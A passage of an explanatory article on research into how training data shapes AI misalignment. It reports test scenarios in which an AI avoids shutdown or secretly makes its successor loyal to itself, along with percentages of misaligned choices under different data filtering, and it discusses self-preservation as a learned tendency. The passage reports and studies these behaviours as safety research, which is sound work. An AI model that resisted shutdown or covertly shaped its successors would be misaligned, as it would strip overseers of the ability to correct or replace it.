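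They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios in which an AI had to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The invented documents covered the scenarios based on articles but not those based on textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
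| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced the misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points, which is good evidence that text about AI contributed to them. The remaining ones may come from documents the filter missed or from human stories about self-preservation. They may also be weak evidence of the model's inclinations, since a model that answered at random would make the misaligned choice half the time.

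Later training can change the effect of material seeded earlier. Tice and colleagues trained all their models further on ordinary examples of helpful and safe answers. Afterwards, the model that had been trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. An experimenter who tested only the finished models might have concluded that those documents were harmless or even beneficial.

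The main obstacle to such experiments is cost. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, which is equivalent to running one chip for more than two years. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training with different random seeds, so the figures for each kind of training text come from a single model. The models were also too weak for long tasks, so the experiment measured choices between written options rather than behaviour in a simulated world.

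The filter may also have missed some relevant text. It removed about 46 billion tokens from the main training data, so if it missed just 1 per cent as much, almost half a billion relevant tokens remained. Tice and colleagues found that adding about that many tokens of invented documents near the end of training substantially changed a model's choices. Those documents were written for that purpose, so leftover text would probably have less effect, but it could still matter.

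Better filters can help with some seeds. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, and the method became more effective as models grew. It also worked despite labelling mistakes, given enough training compute. But *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in few documents and less well for diffuse tendencies such as toxicity. Self-preservation is surely closer to toxicity, because it appears in fables, news reports and biology textbooks.

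Traces of a behaviour in training data can be hard to recognise. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking training examples that would cause unrelated behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read the examples predicted the effects correctly in only 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

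Testing Masumori and Ikegami's explanation would require a much broader filter than the one Tice and colleagues used, because the suspected source of the behaviour is human writing about staying alive rather than writing about AI. A model trained without text about hunger, injury or death might let its energy run out only because it had not learned what "die" means.
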